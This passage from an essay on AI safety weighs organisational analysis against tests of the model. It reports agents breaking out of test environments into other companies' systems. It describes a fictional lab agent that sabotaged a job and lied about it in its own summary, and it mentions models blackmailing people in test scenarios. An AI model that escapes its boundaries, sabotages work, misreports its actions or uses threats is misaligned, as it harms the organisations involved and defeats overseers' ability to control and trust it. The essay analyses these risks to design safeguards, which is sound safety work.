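Kroll and colleagues would object to much of this discussion. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when such questions distract from how risk arises in real organisations. In their view, better alignment improves only one component, and AI companies can rush work, have bad incentives and ignore warnings even if none of their models scheme.

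In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems in tests after a configuration error gave them internet access (both reported in bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). Kroll and colleagues want investigators to look for causes like this configuration error. If Anthropic had explained its incidents only by the models' behaviour, it might have left the error in place for the next test. But OpenAI's case shows that a company also has to consider what an agent may do to get around a boundary.

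Carlucci and colleagues offer a way to study both, because their control structure for an AI developer includes the coding agent as well as the people who oversee it. One hazard they list is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Analysing it requires evidence about the model and about who updates the safeguards. They present their methods as an addition to tests of the model, since each can find problems the other would miss.

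In the fictional laboratory, an analyst who looked only at the agent would see that it sabotaged a job and lied about it, while one who looked only at the organisation would see that the team had switched off the job's safety checks, restricted the agent's ability to post objections, and relied on the agent's own summary of the run. A single control structure shows both sets of facts, and shows that the team's feedback came from the part it was trying to control. The remedy is to confirm the job's settings from records that the agent cannot change, as R-4 does for payments. This would also catch an honest mistake, so the team could adopt it without first agreeing on whether agents scheme.

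The objection still has some force, because companies have limited time and money. Months spent making a model less likely to blackmail people in fictional office scenarios may do less for safety than a week spent checking which systems its agents can reach. But organisational analysis cannot fully replace tests of the model. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming good faith, and FRAM assumes it too. This is usually fair to people and helps investigators get honest answers, but if an analyst extends the assumption to an agent, nobody will ask whether the agent's reports are true.

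An analyst who drops the assumption must choose a replacement. Carlucci and colleagues could not estimate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, because none has happened and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. They also set aside HAZOP, a method in which analysts look for deviations from a process's intended design, partly because it is poorly suited to analyzing adversaries. The firm can assume the worst about its payment agent, because the payment software limits the damage whatever the agent's aims are. The developer of a research agent cannot easily do this, because useful research requires access to the code and experiments that a hostile agent would sabotage.
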